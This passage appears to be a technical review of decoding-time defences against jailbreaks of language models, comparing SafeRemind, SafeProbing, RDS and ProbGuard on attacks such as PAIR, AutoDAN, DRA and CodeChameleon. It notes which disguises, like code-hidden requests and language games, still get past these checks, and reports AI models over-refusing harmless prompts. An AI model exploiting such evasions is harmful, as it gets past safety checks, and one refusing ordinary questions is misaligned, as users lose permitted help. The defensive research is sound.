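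Paragraphs in which the model questioned itself made up 15% of the thinking before safe answers and 4% before unsafe ones. The average entropy was 1.30 just before these paragraphs and 1.47 before the others. Kim and colleagues interpret low entropy as a "decision-locking point", where the model has settled on a course and is unlikely to change it unless interrupted. SafeRemind imitates the self-questioning that sometimes occurs naturally at these points.

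A simpler explanation for the lower entropy is that the model might have been about to question itself anyway. Reasoning models often open a self-questioning paragraph with "Wait", and the entropy before the paragraph measures how predictable that first token is. The averages for all four kinds of paragraph were far above 0.5, so they are weak evidence about the moments that trigger SafeRemind. Elsewhere, Kim and colleagues describe the triggers as signs of "latent internal conflict", which fits hesitation better than commitment.

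### Results on plain and disguised requests

Kim and colleagues compared SafeRemind with two other defences. SafeChain fine-tunes a model on examples of safe reasoning. SafeInfer, designed for models that do not reason, changes hidden states and lowers the scores of unsafe tokens. The table gives the share of 100 harmful requests that the 7B model answered safely, as judged by Llama Guard 3. Higher is better, unlike with an attack success rate.

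| Form of the request | No defence | SafeChain | SafeInfer | SafeRemind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 53% | 74% | 66% | 90% |
| DeepInception | 62% | 63% | 63% | 97% |
| PAIR | 68% | 73% | 72% | 91% |
| GCG | 57% | 76% | 62% | 90% |
| AutoDAN | 44% | 71% | 50% | 88% |

SafeRemind also raised the score for plain requests on four other open models. The score rose from 67% to 98% on an 8B DeepSeek model and from 71% to 98% on a 32B one. The gains were smaller on two 32B models that were already fairly safe, from 93% to 99% on QwQ and from 88% to 91% on AM-Thinking-v1. On another set of harmful requests, AM-Thinking-v1's score fell from 88.5% to 85%.

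Without a defence, the model scored better on safety when requests were disguised in DeepInception's nested fiction than when they were plain. Kim and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek's training already covered well-known jailbreak templates. But only 8% of the answers to DeepInception contained refusal phrases, compared with 52% for plain requests. Most of the answers rated safe were evidently stories that either contained little usable harmful content or were wrongly classified by Llama Guard.

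For requests hidden in fiction, SafeRemind raised the share of answers with refusal phrases to 87%. This is better evidence that the reminder gets the model to refuse such requests than the safety score is. For requests rewritten by PAIR, the share reached only 47%.

These scores cover only the final answer. If a service shows users the model's reasoning, harmful material could appear there before the reminder. The attacks targeted the undefended model, so the results do not show how SafeRemind performs against an adaptive attack.

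### Over-refusal, reasoning ability and running time

SafeRemind's main drawback is over-refusal. On XSTest's harmless prompts, the 7B model's refusal rate rose from 4.4% to 19.2% at the default threshold of 0.5, and to 27.2% at 1.0. Kim and colleagues describe the refused prompts as sensitive or ambiguous, but one of their examples, "What kind of drug is crack?", is an ordinary factual question.

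SafeRemind reduced reasoning ability only slightly. Accuracy fell from 88.4% to 86.2% on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, and from 39.9% to 37.4% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The GPQA drop amounts to five questions out of 198. SafeInfer, by comparison, cut the MATH-500 score to 51.6%.

Kim and colleagues say that SafeRemind adds no computation because the model calculates the probabilities anyway, but they report no running times. The model still has to process the reminder, which may lengthen or shorten the rest of the thinking.

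Measurements of a related method, SafeThink, suggest the delay is small. Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues designed it for models that reason about images and text (*Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps*, 2026). A separate classifier scores each reasoning step, and the software replaces an unsafe step with a new one that follows the words "Wait, think safely". Average response times rose by 1% to 7% on five models, even with the extra classifier.

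### Whether the timing matters

To test whether entropy is a good guide to when to insert reminders, Kim and colleagues compared SafeRemind with reminders at fixed places. They also reversed the rule, inserting a reminder when entropy was *above* the threshold. All these results are for the 7B model.

| When the software adds a reminder | Safe answers to harmful requests | Refusals of harmless prompts | MATH-500 accuracy |
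|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 53% | 4.4% | 88.4% |
| Always, in the prompt | 86% | 29.2% | 63.2% |
| Always, in the thinking | 100% | 31.6% | 79.6% |
| Always, in the answer | 99% | 23.6% | 74.4% |
| Entropy below 0.5 (default) | 90% | 19.2% | 86.2% |
| Entropy below 1.0 | 94% | 27.2% | – |
| Entropy below 2.0 | 96% | 28.0% | – |
| Entropy above 0.5 | 90% | 24.4% | – |
| Entropy above 1.0 | 86% | 18.4% | – |
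| Entropy above 1.5 | 73% | 8.8% | – |

SafeRemind preserved mathematical ability better than any fixed placement. (The paper's text gives a 14-point loss on MATH-500 for constant reminders in the thinking, but its table lists a loss of 8.8 there and 14 for reminders in the answer.) But fixed reminders gave more protection in two of the three places. They also reached every response, whereas SafeRemind adds a reminder only if entropy falls low enough. Its smaller side effects could come from using fewer reminders rather than from timing them better. Kim and colleagues did not test the same number of reminders at random points, which would separate these explanations.

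The closest alternative to SafeRemind's rule is the reverse, which intervenes when entropy is high. Kim and colleagues conclude that intervening at low entropy is consistently safer, but both rules scored 90% at a threshold of 0.5. Comparing them at the same threshold is also misleading, because raising it makes the low-entropy rule intervene more often and the high-entropy rule less often.

Settings with similar over-refusal make a fairer comparison. Intervening below 0.5 gave 90% safe answers and 19.2% refusals of harmless prompts, while intervening above 1.0 gave 86% and 18.4%. The gap of four safe answers in 100 could easily be noise, since the safety score varied by similar amounts when Kim and colleagues allowed up to two, three or four reminders per response (96%, 92% and 97% respectively). Most of the benefit seems to come from giving the reminder at all.

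The reminder's wording has a clearer effect. When the model generated its own reminder for each request, the safety score was 68% instead of 90%. Ghosal and colleagues likewise found that phrases mentioning safety redirected harmful reasoning but "Wait, think again" did not, so interrupting the model is evidently not enough on its own.

The reminder's position in the thinking may matter too. Ghosal and colleagues found that allowing interventions only in the first one to three reasoning steps was usually enough. In Yang and colleagues' tests, starting the thinking with a single safety-related word, such as "Safety", cut attack success from 49.2% to 20.1% on a 7B DeepSeek model and from 37.4% to 4.5% on an 8B one. This makes SafeRemind's threshold tests harder to interpret. With one reminder per response, a higher threshold can only move the reminder earlier or leave it in the same place,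 so any gain in safety could come from the earlier position.

Wang and colleagues provide the best evidence that timing reminders well can reduce over-refusal, though they used a different signal to time them. Their method looks for a token that receives unusually high attention from later tokens, which they take to mark the point where the model stops restating the request and starts exploring it. On XSTest, where 1 is the best score, reminders at the start of the thinking scored 0.37 and 0.56 on their two measures, while reminders timed by attention scored 0.89 and 0.81 and protected about as well against harmful requests.

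### An independent test

Ri and colleagues tested a variant of SafeRemind on four newer models. The variant intervened when entropy dropped sharply relative to the preceding ten tokens, used a shorter reminder without the list of harms, and could interrupt up to three times. The researchers used 2,500 harmful prompts, most of them disguised, and 2,885 harmless ones, many resembling harmful requests. They compared the variant with a fixed method that starts the thinking with "Let's think about safety first." Each cell gives the attack success rate, then the refusal rate on harmless prompts.

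| Model | No defence | Reminders timed by entropy | Fixed reminder at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.9%, 6.0% | 80.8%, 11.0% | 68.2%, 13.5% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 70.6%, 21.2% | 32.5%, 44.9% | 30.7%, 49.1% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 47.3%, 38.5% | 33.3%, 70.4% | 31.9%, 71.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 26.5%, 44.9% | 21.3%, 49.2% | 22.5%, 48.8% |

On three of the models, timing the reminders by entropy gave almost the same balance of protection and over-refusal as using a fixed sentence. On Qwen3-8B, the fixed sentence stopped more attacks but caused slightly more over-refusal. The wordings also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of timing. The original SafeRemind might do better than the modified version tested.

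Ri and colleagues also counted how often a model's thinking switched between leaning towards refusal and leaning towards compliance. With the SafeRemind variant, these switches fell from 1.43 to 0.30 per response on Olmo-3 and also became rarer on the other three models. They might have become more common if the reminders had made models reconsider. Ri and colleagues conclude that the reminders mostly push models towards refusing, without making them weigh the request more carefully.

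## SafeProbing and RDS, which use the model's own recognition of harm

SafeRemind adds text to make a model reconsider, whereas SafeProbing adds text only to take a measurement. It appends a phrase to the unfinished answer, measures how probable certain next words are, and discards the phrase. Root Defense Strategies (RDS) takes its measurements from the model's hidden states instead. Both methods rely on the claim that a model can still recognise harm after it has begun a harmful answer, even though its tendency to continue fluently keeps it writing. "Recognise" here means only that the model's probabilities or hidden states differ between harmful and harmless text.

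### Evidence that recognition persists

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing*, began by observing that several models, when jailbroken, sometimes add a warning after giving a harmful answer. They infer that information about the harm was present in the model all along. But the warning could also be stylistic, since people who write about dangerous subjects often end with one. Direct measurements are therefore better evidence.

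Phan, Li and Lei (2025) made such measurements in *Think Twice, Generate Once*. Every 32 tokens, their software puts the partial answer into a sentence that stops before a verdict, and compares the probabilities of "harmless" and "harmful" as the next word. If "harmful" is more probable, the model returns to the last point that passed this check and continues from there. The method requires no training, and it cut AutoDAN's success rate on Llama-3.1-8B from 72.9% to zero.

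Zhang and colleagues inserted the tokens that normally mark the start of the model's turn into the middle of an answer. A simple classifier using the hidden states at those tokens separated harmful from harmless conversations with more than 99.5% accuracy. It did much worse with the hidden state at the last token the model had written. Information about harm is apparently present during a harmful answer but becomes easy to read only when something interrupts the text. When Claude Sonnet 4 continued from the inserted tokens, it refused more than 95% of the time, even after 500 tokens of harmful text.

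However, models do not always refuse requests they recognise as harmful. *Prefix Probing* (2025) describes models that judged a request risky when asked, but still gave a harmful answer in about 5% of cases.

### How SafeProbing scores a partial answer

SafeProbing's test phrase is "Note that this is illegal and unethical". The software appends the first four words to the partial answer and measures how well the last three fit:

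$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(d_i \mid x, y_{1:t}, s, d_{<i})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_{1:t}$ is the answer so far, $s$ is "Note that this is", and $d_1, \dots, d_n$ are the tokens of "illegal and unethical". A low score means the model gives these words a high probability of coming next. For example, three tokens with probabilities of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.7 would give a score of 0.23, while probabilities of 0.001, 0.5 and 0.1 would give 3.3.

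The software runs this test at a random 20% of decoding steps. If a score falls below 2.0, which corresponds to a typical token probability of about 0.14, the model stops and the user receives a fixed refusal. Otherwise the user receives the model's answer unchanged, because the test phrase never becomes part of the text. The service must hold the answer until the checks are complete.

The test's effectiveness depends heavily on when it is run. In one harmful answer that Zhao and colleagues analysed, the score was 4.37 after the introduction, between 0.07 and 0.23 during the harmful instructions, and 5.29 after closing remarks about preventing the crime. The score evidently reflects the most recent text more than the answer as a whole, so a check at the end can miss harm in the middle. AutoDAN-Turbo, an attack program that builds a library of strategies, succeeded on 73.3% of harmful goals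 against an undefended Qwen2.5-7B. A single check at the end reduced this only to 71.2%, while checks at 20% of steps reduced it to 4.0%.

Checking 5% of steps was nearly as effective, at 6.9%. Harmful instructions are usually long enough to be caught this way. If each step has an independent 5% chance of being checked, a harmful passage of 20 tokens escapes all checks about 36% of the time, but a passage of 100 tokens escapes less than 1% of the time.

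### A fine-tuned copy does the scoring

Harmful and harmless answers had overlapping scores, so Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of the model to separate them better. They used 900 labelled examples and converted the score into a number between 0 and 1:

$$f(L) = \frac{2}{1 + e^{\beta L}}$$

With $\beta = 0.5$, a score of 0 becomes 1, a score of 2 becomes 0.54 and a score of 8 becomes 0.04. Training pushes $f$ towards 1 after harmful answers and towards 0 after harmless ones. During training, $L$ covers the whole test phrase instead of only its last three words. The copy only scores, and the original model still writes the answer.

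Most of the protection did not depend on this training. Averaged over three attacks, the success rate against Qwen2.5 was 82% with no defence, 9.7% when the original model did the scoring, and 6.9% when the fine-tuned copy did. For Mistral-7B, the rates were 89%, 12.6% and 2.2%. This is good evidence that the original models already had much of the information needed for the scoring.

The choice of test phrase has weaker support. Zhao and colleagues compared four phrases only on harmful answers and preferred "illegal and unethical" because it had the lowest scores. But a phrase could also score low because it is common everywhere. The best phrase is the one with the largest gap in scores between harmful and harmless text.

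### How well SafeProbing worked

The main tests used seven attacks on Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, with Llama Guard 3 as the judge. The table shows attack success rates for five attacks and the average for all seven. DRA disguises a request and has the model reconstruct it.

| Attack | Qwen2.5, no defence | Qwen2.5, SafeProbing | Mistral, no defence | Mistral, SafeProbing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | 86.0% | 2.9% | 88.5% | 0.6% |
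| PAIR | 51.0% | 9.4% | 67.1% | 5.6% |
| ReNeLLM | 79.6% | 12.1% | 99.2% | 3.8% |
| DRA | 94.4% | 4.4% | 84.4% | 1.7% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 73.3% | 4.0% | 84.8% | 1.0% |
| Average of seven | 69.0% | 4.9% | 87.7% | 1.8% |

SafeDecoding, which strengthens refusals only in the first two tokens, left the average at 67.3% on Qwen2.5 and 80.7% on Mistral. Asking the model to judge its own finished answer worked much better, with averages of 19.9% and 6.4%. Explicitly asking the model at the end of its answer can therefore detect a good deal of harm, even though SafeProbing's phrase often fails at that point.

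SafeProbing helped less with HEx-PHI, a set of openly harmful requests. On Qwen2.5, it reduced the share that got a harmful answer only from 13.8% to 9.0%. Some of these requests may break a company's rules without asking for anything illegal, so the test phrase may not fit the answers well.

Results on three other models were good against most attacks but not against DRA, which still succeeded 25% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B, 31% on Qwen3-8B and 39% on GLM-4-9B. Without a defence, DRA succeeded 82% to 92% of the time.

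SafeProbing refused 18 of XSTest's harmless prompts on Qwen2.5 and 11 on Mistral, or about 7% and 4% if Zhao and colleagues used all 250. When the original Qwen2.5 did the scoring, raising the threshold from 2.0 to 2.5 cut the average attack success rate from 9.7% to 6.9% but increased refusals from 23 to 38. Checking more often should also cause more false alarms, because a single low score stops the answer, but Zhao and colleagues did not measure this.

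The defence had almost no effect on ordinary answers. Accuracy on school mathematics problems stayed at 81% for Qwen2.5 and 49% for Mistral, and average quality ratings fell by 0.01 and 0.05 on a five-point scale. On Qwen2.5, responses took 1.48 times as long with checks at 20% of steps and 1.12 times as long with checks at 5%.

### The pilot experiment behind RDS

Zeng, Shang and colleagues (2025) began *Root Defense Strategies* with a pilot experiment on five open models. They recorded each model's hidden states for 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests and trained a linear classifier to tell the two groups apart. They then applied this classifier to the model's answers, mainly to the first eight tokens.

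The classifier did poorly as a one-step test. It placed most tokens from harmful answers on the harmless side of its boundary, and some tokens from refusals on the harmful side. But among answers to harmful requests, refusals consistently lay closer to the harmful side than compliant answers did. Zeng and colleagues conclude that a model can distinguish harmful from harmless tokens if the judgement is relative and repeated at every step. They add that a single judgement is not enough, because a model sometimes refuses and then complies.

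The pilot only weakly supports this conclusion. The paper's appendix lists just 14 harmful answers to the 500 prompts (100 for each model), nine from Llama-3 and five from Vicuna 7B. The evidence consists of plots, and the accuracy of one-step and multi-step judgement is not compared. The classifier also gave higher harmfulness scores to refusals than to harmful answers. It was trained on requests, so it may detect that the model is treating the request as harmful, which would be clearest when the model refuses.

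### How RDS chooses each token

At every step, RDS takes the model's $k$ most likely next tokens and estimates the hidden state $h^k$ that would follow each one. The classifier subtracts the average hidden state $u$, reduces the result to a few main directions of variation $V$, and calculates a score:

$$c_k = W^\top V^\top (h^k - u) + b$$

The weights $W$ and the constant $b$ come from the training on requests. Zeng and colleagues say that RDS favours the less harmful tokens, but their equation selects the candidate with the highest score. This fits the pilot, where refusals scored higher. If "Sure" scored −1.2 and "Sorry" scored 0.8, RDS would select "Sorry", even if the model gave "Sure" a much higher probability.

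Because RDS repeats this choice throughout the answer, it can steer the answer away from harm in the middle of a sentence. In the paper, one safe but clumsy answer opens with "The best way of stealing a car is" and continues with "not advisable".

Running the full model on every candidate token would be slow, so RDS borrows a component from speculative decoding, in which a small, fast predictor proposes tokens and the full model verifies them. The component has one fully connected layer and one decoder layer, and it predicts the next hidden state from the current one and a candidate token. The paper's equations do not include the usual verification by the full model, and this omission may partly explain why RDS is fast.

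### How well RDS worked

Zeng and colleagues tested RDS on three sets of openly harmful requests. The table gives the average share of these requests that each model answered, the share of XSTest's harmless prompts that it refused, and its speed.

| Model | Harmful requests answered, before → after | Harmless prompts refused, before → after | Tokens per second, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 42.3% → 5.3% | 4% → 0% | 42 → 73 |
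| Vicuna 13B | 28.0% → 1.3% | 20% → 12% | 32 → 78 |
| Qwen2 7B | 6.0% → 0% | 12% → 12% | 35 → 73 |
| Llama-2 7B | 9.0% → 0% | 64% → 64% | 42 → 98 |
| Llama-3 8B | 2.0% → 0% | 12% → 12% | 39 → 70 |

RDS made the Vicuna models much safer without adding refusals. The other three models had little room to improve, and none of the tests used disguised requests, so the results are weak evidence of how well RDS stops jailbreaks. SafeDecoding had similar safety scores but refused between 60% and 96% of the XSTest prompts.

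RDS's speed gain comes entirely from the small predictor. Without it, RDS ran at 17 to 22 tokens per second, roughly half the speed of the undefended models. An undefended model could also use such a predictor, so the comparison does not show that RDS can run without slowing the model. Quality ratings for ordinary answers fell from 4.49 to 4.38 on Vicuna 13B and from 4.63 to 4.42 on Llama-2, a larger drop than with SafeProbing.

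Unlike LightDefense, RDS can choose only among the tokens that the model already ranks highly, so it cannot produce a refusal if none of them leads to one. It also cannot prevent the refusal of a harmless request if all of them lead to one.

The classifier separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly on most datasets, but its AUC on XSTest was between 0.65 and 0.89. Zeng and colleagues suspect that alarming words in harmless requests cause it to misclassify them.

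### Recognition is different from uncertainty

Entropy and first-token confidence ignore what the tokens mean. SafeProbing also uses token probabilities, but only those of chosen words used to judge the text. A model may be almost certain of the next word in a set of harmful instructions, so that entropy is close to zero, yet still give "illegal and unethical" a very high probability as the continuation of the test phrase. SafeProbing would stop this answer, but a detector based on uncertainty would miss it.

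The meaning of the test phrase also determines whether a high or a low score is suspicious. FJD relied on the assumption that jailbreaks lower a model's confidence, which was often wrong on Vicuna. But the direction is still uncertain with hidden states, as the reversed scores in the RDS pilot show.

Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, found a similar reversal for prompts. They measured how strongly Llama-3.1-8B's internal signals marked a prompt as harmful before the model wrote anything. Putting 100 harmful requests into jailbreak templates raised the share that got a harmful answer from 5% to 27%, while the AUC for telling harmful from harmless requests fell from 0.936 to 0.803. Among the disguised requests, the 27 that succeeded tended to score as less harmful than the 73 that failed, so the harm signal predicted success with an AUC of only 0.22. But a classifier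 trained to predict success from the same internal features reached 0.93, so the features contained information about which attacks would work.

*Latent Safety Probes* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) likewise separates recognising a harmful request from predicting an unsafe answer. For one request that Llama-3.1-8B refused, the paper's classifiers scored 0.998 for a harmful request but only 0.069 for an unsafe answer. A detector that blocks every harmful request may therefore mostly stop requests that the model would have refused anyway.

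### When the partial answer also looks harmless

Detectors that read hidden states at the end of the prompt miss many disguised requests. In *Before the Last Token* (2026), such detectors caught 64% to 87% of jailbreaks on three models, and the hidden states of the jailbreaks they missed had moved away from the direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) describes a detector that blocked 89 of 100 plain harmful prompts but none of 300 prompts from an adaptive attack.

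SafeProbing and RDS have more information because they also use the answer. Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, found that the first third of an answer was nearly as informative as the whole answer for separate classifiers that read the text. But using the answer helps less if the disguise carries over into it and makes it look harmless too.

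Phan and colleagues acknowledge that their method can catch only what the model recognises as harmful. Even with checks throughout the answer, CodeChameleon, an attack that hides requests in code, still succeeded 60.5% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B and 30.2% on Qwen2.5-7B. Prompts that set up a language game succeeded 46.2% and 84.8% of the time, respectively. Without the defence, both kinds of attack succeeded at least 88% of the time, so the checks caught some harmful answers, but far fewer than with AutoDAN. SafeProbing's weaker results against DRA may have the same cause, although Zhao and colleagues did not examine why those answers passed.

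False claims of permission, like those that may appear in the Cisco Talos logs, are as hard to detect from the answer as from the prompt. A model that correctly judges the text to be legitimate security work will let it through.

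## ProbGuard, which forecasts whether an unfinished answer will become harmful

*ProbGuard* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) trains a separate guard model to estimate how likely the finished answer is to be harmful, using the token distributions from the first few steps. SafeProbing instead tests whether the text so far already looks illegal. The start of an answer often shows little harm. A model that has written only "Sure, here is an overview" might go on to explain a crime, or it might stay general and leave out anything dangerous.

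The prompt alone does not determine whether an answer will become harmful. Mishra and colleagues gave 6,000 prompts, 53% of them labelled malicious, to seven open models. Only 509 prompts got a harmful answer from at least one model. Of those, 159 got one from exactly one model, and only 18 got one from all seven. A forecast therefore needs some information about the model that is answering, and the opening of the answer provides it.

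### Risk as an average over continuations

After $k$ decoding steps, a model $L$ with prompt $x$ is in a state $S_k$, from which it could still produce many different full answers $R$. Suppose a judge $J$ gives each full answer a 1 if it is unsafe and a 0 if it is safe. The risk is then

$$C_k = P\big(J(R) = 1 \mid x, S_k\big) = \mathbb{E}_{R \sim L(\cdot \mid x, S_k)}\big[J(R)\big]$$

The probability equals the expected verdict because the average of a list of zeros and ones is the share of ones.

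This risk differs from entropy, which can be high even when every likely opening leads to a refusal and the risk is close to zero. Entropy may also be low while the outcome is still open, as when the model is almost certain that its next word is "I". FJD treats low confidence as suspicious, whereas ProbGuard learns from examples which patterns tend to precede harm.

*Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) had already introduced StreamGuard, which estimates a similar average from the text of a partial answer. The paper compares it with a boundary detector of the same size, which looks for the point at which the text has become unsafe. StreamGuard raised an alarm before the end of the marked unsafe sentence in 92.6% of 813 unsafe answers, compared with 89.9% for the boundary detector. It missed 4.9% of the answers entirely, compared with 7.9%. Both flagged about 4.5%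 of harmless answers that shared vocabulary with unsafe requests, so StreamGuard's earlier warnings did not come from flagging more answers of every kind.

Unlike StreamGuard, ProbGuard takes the token distributions as input as well as the chosen tokens. Its training targets come from the answering model's own continuations, whereas StreamGuard used continuations from a fixed mixture of four models.

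### Training targets from 16 continuations

A language model has far too many possible continuations for anyone to compute the average exactly. Huang and colleagues estimate it by Monte Carlo sampling, which means drawing random examples and averaging them. For each partial answer, the model continues 16 times from the same point, for up to 512 tokens at temperature 1. An automated judge labels each result, and the training target is the share it labels unsafe:

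$$\widetilde{C}_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} J\big(R_k^{(n)}\big), \qquad N = 16$$

If 4 of the 16 continuations are unsafe, the target is 0.25. Another 16 would probably give a slightly different number. The standard error, which measures the typical size of this random variation, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25 \times 0.75}{16}} \approx 0.11$$

The true risk could therefore plausibly be anywhere from about 0.10 to 0.49, and halving the error would take four times as many continuations.

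The typical error is smaller than this, because the random variation shrinks as the risk approaches 0 or 1. Huang and colleagues compared estimates from 16 continuations with estimates from 128 for the same partial answers by Qwen3-8B. The typical difference was 0.07, and 3.6% of the partial answers switched between safe and unsafe.

Sampling more continuations cannot correct the judge's mistakes. The judge, CalibEval, is a classifier built on RoBERTa-large. On a set of answers with existing labels, it flagged 94.4% of the unsafe ones and 5.8% of the safe ones. If it made errors at these rates on every continuation, a partial answer with no risk would still get an average target of 0.058, and one with a true risk of 0.25 would get about 0.28. GPT-5 matched the labels less well, flagging 99.6% of unsafe answers but also 41.4% of safe ones. CalibEval may have matched them better because it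 learned from similar labels, so the comparison doesn't show that it is the better judge in general.

Training then adjusts ProbGuard's prediction $\widehat{C}$ to minimise

$$-\big[\widetilde{C}\log \widehat{C} + (1-\widetilde{C})\log(1-\widehat{C})\big]$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $\widehat{C} = \widetilde{C}$, so the best prediction for a target of 0.25 is 0.25. Labelling each partial answer from a single completed answer would give targets with the same long-run average but much more noise. After training, ProbGuard makes its forecast directly, so the service doesn't need to generate extra continuations.

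### Turning token distributions into an input

ProbGuard is a language model fine-tuned from Qwen3 in versions with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters. It receives the user's prompt, followed by one list of numbers for each step of the answer.

Language models represent every token by an embedding, a list of numbers learned in training. At each step, the software takes the answering model's 50 most likely tokens, rescales their probabilities to add up to one, and averages their embeddings with those probabilities as weights:

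$$z_i = \sum_{j=1}^{50} \bar{p}_{i,j}\, e_{i,j}$$

Here $\bar{p}_{i,j}$ is the rescaled probability of candidate $j$ at step $i$, and $e_{i,j}$ is its embedding. Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, with $(1, 0)$ for "Sorry" and $(0, 1)$ for "Sure". If the model gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.6 and "Sure" 0.4, ProbGuard receives $(0.6, 0.4)$. If the model then picks "Sorry", a guard that works from text would receive $(1, 0)$, which doesn't show that "Sure" had a probability of 0.4.

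ProbGuard uses its own embeddings rather than the answering model's, so it works with models that have other vocabularies. It converts each candidate token to text and splits that text into its own tokens. If one candidate becomes two tokens, it averages their embeddings. Hidden states have no common form like text, because each model develops its own internal coordinates during training. The hundredth number in a Llama hidden state, for example, has no fixed relation to the hundredth number in a Qwen one.

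The averages in this input don't show which candidate the model picked. This probably matters little, because the model usually picks the likeliest candidate and all later distributions depend on that choice.

### Two scores for a probability forecast

Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. If a guard is well calibrated, about 30% of the answers that it gives a risk of 0.3 turn out to be unsafe. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine guard models and found that they tended to be overconfident. Several gave most of their verdicts a confidence above 90%. Calibration under jailbreaks could be poor even when classification was accurate.

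The expected calibration error (ECE) sorts forecasts into bins, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2. For each bin $B_b$, it takes the gap between the average forecast and the average target, and then averages the gaps, weighted by the number of cases in each bin:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{10} \frac{|B_b|}{M}\,\Big|\,\text{mean target in } B_b - \text{mean forecast in } B_b\Big|$$

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the target over all $M$ cases:

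$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\big(\widetilde{C}_i - \widehat{C}_i\big)^2$$

Lower is better for both ECE and the Brier score, but ECE can be misleading by itself. If a guard forecasts 0.5 for two partial answers whose targets are 0 and 1, the average forecast equals the average target, so the ECE is zero even though the guard cannot distinguish the two answers. The Brier score is 0.25 rather than zero because each forecast is off by 0.5.

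The Brier score usually compares a forecast with a single outcome, recorded as 0 or 1, as in *Calibrating the Confidence of Large Language Models by Eliciting Fidelity* (2024). Huang and colleagues instead compare ProbGuard's forecasts with the share of unsafe continuations, following *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026), which compares a model's confidence with its average accuracy over many sampled answers. This produces much lower scores. If the true risk is 0.25, a perfect forecast scores 0 against the risk itself but about 0.19 on average against single outcomes ($0.25 \times 0.75^2 + 0.75 \times 0.25^2$). ProbGuard's Brier scores are therefore not comparable with those of studies that use single outcomes.

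### Calibration on three models and three datasets

Huang and colleagues compared ProbGuard with 13 other methods, including guard models, streaming monitors and classifiers that use hidden states. They used 1,000 prompts from each of three safety datasets and made every forecast after ten decoding steps. The table lists the scores of the 8B version of ProbGuard next to the lowest score among the other methods in the same test.

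| Answering model | Dataset | Brier, ProbGuard | Brier, best other | ECE, ProbGuard | ECE, best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | PKU | 0.014 | 0.115 | 0.025 | 0.098 |
| Qwen3-8B | WildGuard | 0.022 | 0.117 | 0.026 | 0.100 |
| Qwen3-8B | S-Eval | 0.056 | 0.211 | 0.054 | 0.119 |
| Llama-3 8B | PKU | 0.023 | 0.088 | 0.028 | 0.108 |
| Llama-3 8B | WildGuard | 0.033 | 0.084 | 0.047 | 0.124 |
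| Llama-3 8B | S-Eval | 0.069 | 0.134 | 0.099 | 0.094 |
| Gemma 2 9B | PKU | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.007 | 0.009 |
| Gemma 2 9B | WildGuard | 0.012 | 0.039 | 0.013 | 0.029 |
| Gemma 2 9B | S-Eval | 0.027 | 0.070 | 0.035 | 0.060 |

ProbGuard had the lowest Brier score in all nine tests and the lowest ECE in eight. The exception was Llama-3 with S-Eval, where ShieldHead, a hidden-state classifier, had a slightly lower ECE, although the paper's abstract claims that ProbGuard had the best calibration in all nine. ProbGuard's average Brier score was 0.029, and the next lowest was Qwen3Guard-Stream's 0.142.

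On Qwen3-8B with PKU, ProbGuard's Brier score may be close to the best possible. The targets there typically differ by 0.07 from the values that 128 continuations would give, so even a perfect forecast would score roughly $0.07^2 \approx 0.005$.

The gap between ProbGuard and the other methods is harder to interpret, because most of them weren't built to forecast harm. Llama Guard, for example, classifies a given text as safe or unsafe. After ten tokens the text usually contains nothing unsafe, so "safe" can be correct for the text so far but a bad forecast of the full answer. Liu and colleagues also found that simple corrections, such as adjusting the temperature of a guard's output, improve calibration without retraining, but Huang and colleagues describe no such correction for the methods they compared.

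Another problem is that the same judge labelled continuations for both training and evaluation, according to its model page, *CalibEval*. ProbGuard is therefore scored as correct when it predicts CalibEval's verdicts, including the wrong ones, whereas the other methods were trained on different labels.

### What the full distribution adds

ProbGuard combines a new training target with a new input, and a further experiment helps to separate them. Huang and colleagues trained a version on the same targets but gave it the tokens of the partial answer in place of the distributions. They tested both versions on PKU:

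| Answering model | Brier, tokens only | Brier, distributions | ECE, tokens only | ECE, distributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0159 | 0.0141 | 0.0179 | 0.0249 |
| Llama-3 8B | 0.0286 | 0.0227 | 0.0409 | 0.0275 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0055 | 0.0043 | 0.0058 | 0.0070 |

The distributions lowered the Brier score by 11% to 22%, but the token version had the better ECE on two of the three models. The token version also beat all 13 other methods on Brier score in these tests. It achieved 98% of ProbGuard's improvement over the best of them on Qwen3-8B and 91% on Llama-3. Most of the gain evidently comes from training on forecasts of the finished answer, which doesn't require access to probabilities.

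Ten tokens provide far more information than one, and the guard also has the prompt. This helps reconcile the result with Ri and colleagues' finding that the identity of an answer's first token is nearly useless for predicting a refusal.

It is unclear how much ProbGuard learns from the prompt alone, because the experiment did not test a version that was given none of the answer. It may be a lot, since increasing the number of steps from 5 to 20 lowered the 8B version's Brier score only from 0.0174 to 0.0157. Either the first five distributions contain nearly all the useful information or much of it was already in the prompt. In Mishra and colleagues' study, four of five fine-tuned classifiers had some success with the prompt alone. Between 46% and 49% of their alarms were correct, compared with 58% to 64% when they were also given the full answer.

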